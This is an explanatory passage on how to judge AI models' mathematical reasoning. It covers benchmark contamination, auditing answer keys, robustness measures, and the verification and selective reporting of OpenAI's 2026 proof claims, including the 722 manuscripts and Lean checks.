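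If about 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a score well above 95% would be a reason to suspect contamination. It would not prove it, because a model may make the same natural mistake as the person who wrote the answer. Auditors who know which questions are faulty can examine the model's answers to those alone. If the model often gives the same wrong answers as the benchmark, and no plausible mistake would lead to them, it has probably seen them before.

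Auditors have to check a sample of the questions that models get right to find faults that raise scores, such as a question whose wording gives away the answer. If they examine only the questions that models get wrong, they will find mostly faults that lower scores.

Readers can seldom tell from developers' own reports how much these problems matter. Nwadike and colleagues cite announcements and technical documents from 2024 and 2025 by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Qwen team. They observe that these documents consistently present progress in reasoning as accuracy. Typical figures are the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt, or the share of its answers that exactly match the official ones.

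Accuracy alone does not measure robustness or consistency, but a developer could measure both with fairly little compute. Running a benchmark in two wordings takes twice the compute of a single run and gives Jiang and Zhai's R, the share of questions that the model gets right both times.

### Problems with no published answer

Unsolved problems avoid the most obvious form of contamination, because a model cannot recite an answer that nobody has written down. They also remain hard after ordinary tests have become too easy. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it gave its models more unsolved mathematical problems once their scores on its existing maths benchmarks had levelled off near the top.

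The cleanest such test is First Proof, from February 2026. Eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research and had never put their solutions online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently offered proofs of all ten, and that experts who checked the proofs found only two correct.

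OpenAI thought that five or six of the ten proofs from one of its internal models were probably right. Mathematicians worked alongside the model, although the rules did not let people contribute mathematical ideas. Their involvement makes it harder to tell how much the model did by itself.

A problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which is useful but not a discovery.

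Even a new result may rest on ideas the model has read. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Applying someone else's idea to a new problem, as mathematicians constantly do, is better described as transfer than as recitation, but these two results were closer to existing work than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

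### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A month earlier, it had published the same model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That proof took a large swarm of agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

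OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had such a translation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

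Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised fourteen others. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two that depended on it, so the 722 are not all independent successes. Reports differ on whether OpenAI's audit or outside experts found the error.

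A successful Lean check is very strong evidence that the formal proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

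Outsiders cannot check some claims. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. The claim adds little to the evidence until others can read the proof.

The proofs that have passed a check are much better evidence of reasoning than a high benchmark score, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer but not a long proof. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them fail. Even a system that tried millions of proofs and kept those that passed Lean would have to choose most of its steps according to how they relate to the problem and to each other, which is close to what Nwadike and colleagues mean by reasoning.

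### How far the skill reaches

A list of successes doesn't show how reliably the model succeeds. Willison (2026) noticed in August that OpenAI had not said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. In October the company said the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each family of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them.

The 9% figure could be too low, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published only results it judged significant. It could also be too high, because some of the proofs may be wrong. Solving 9% of open research problems would be extraordinary for a person, so the rate doesn't indicate weakness.

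But nobody outside OpenAI knows what kinds of problem make up the other 91%. Sutherland has asked the company to publish them. Slips might explain the failures if they are longer versions of problems the model solved, but if they come from particular fields, the model might depend on having read a great deal about a subject. OpenAI also did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance they contained.

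The successes also don't test robustness. An experimenter could take a theorem the model has proved, remove a condition the theorem needs, and ask the model to prove the resulting false statement. A model that works from the conditions should notice the missing one or find a counterexample. A model that follows the outline of a familiar argument may write a convincing proof of the false statement, much as models repeated the old answers to altered riddles. Lean would reject that proof, so the experimenter should examine what the model writes before Lean checks it.

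Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI models, because a program can often check a proof. Developers can then train a model on its own correct proofs, and the model can discard its failed ones. No such checker exists for most legal or medical questions, or for deciding what is worth studying, so skill in proving theorems is only weak evidence of skill in those areas.

Mathematicians' reactions suggest that proving theorems is partly separate from doing useful research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. Experts believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, but two weeks after its release they told NPR that they had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Neither complaint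 counts against the model's reasoning about the problems it solved, because a model can correctly solve a hard problem even when the problem is dull or the proof is unreadable.
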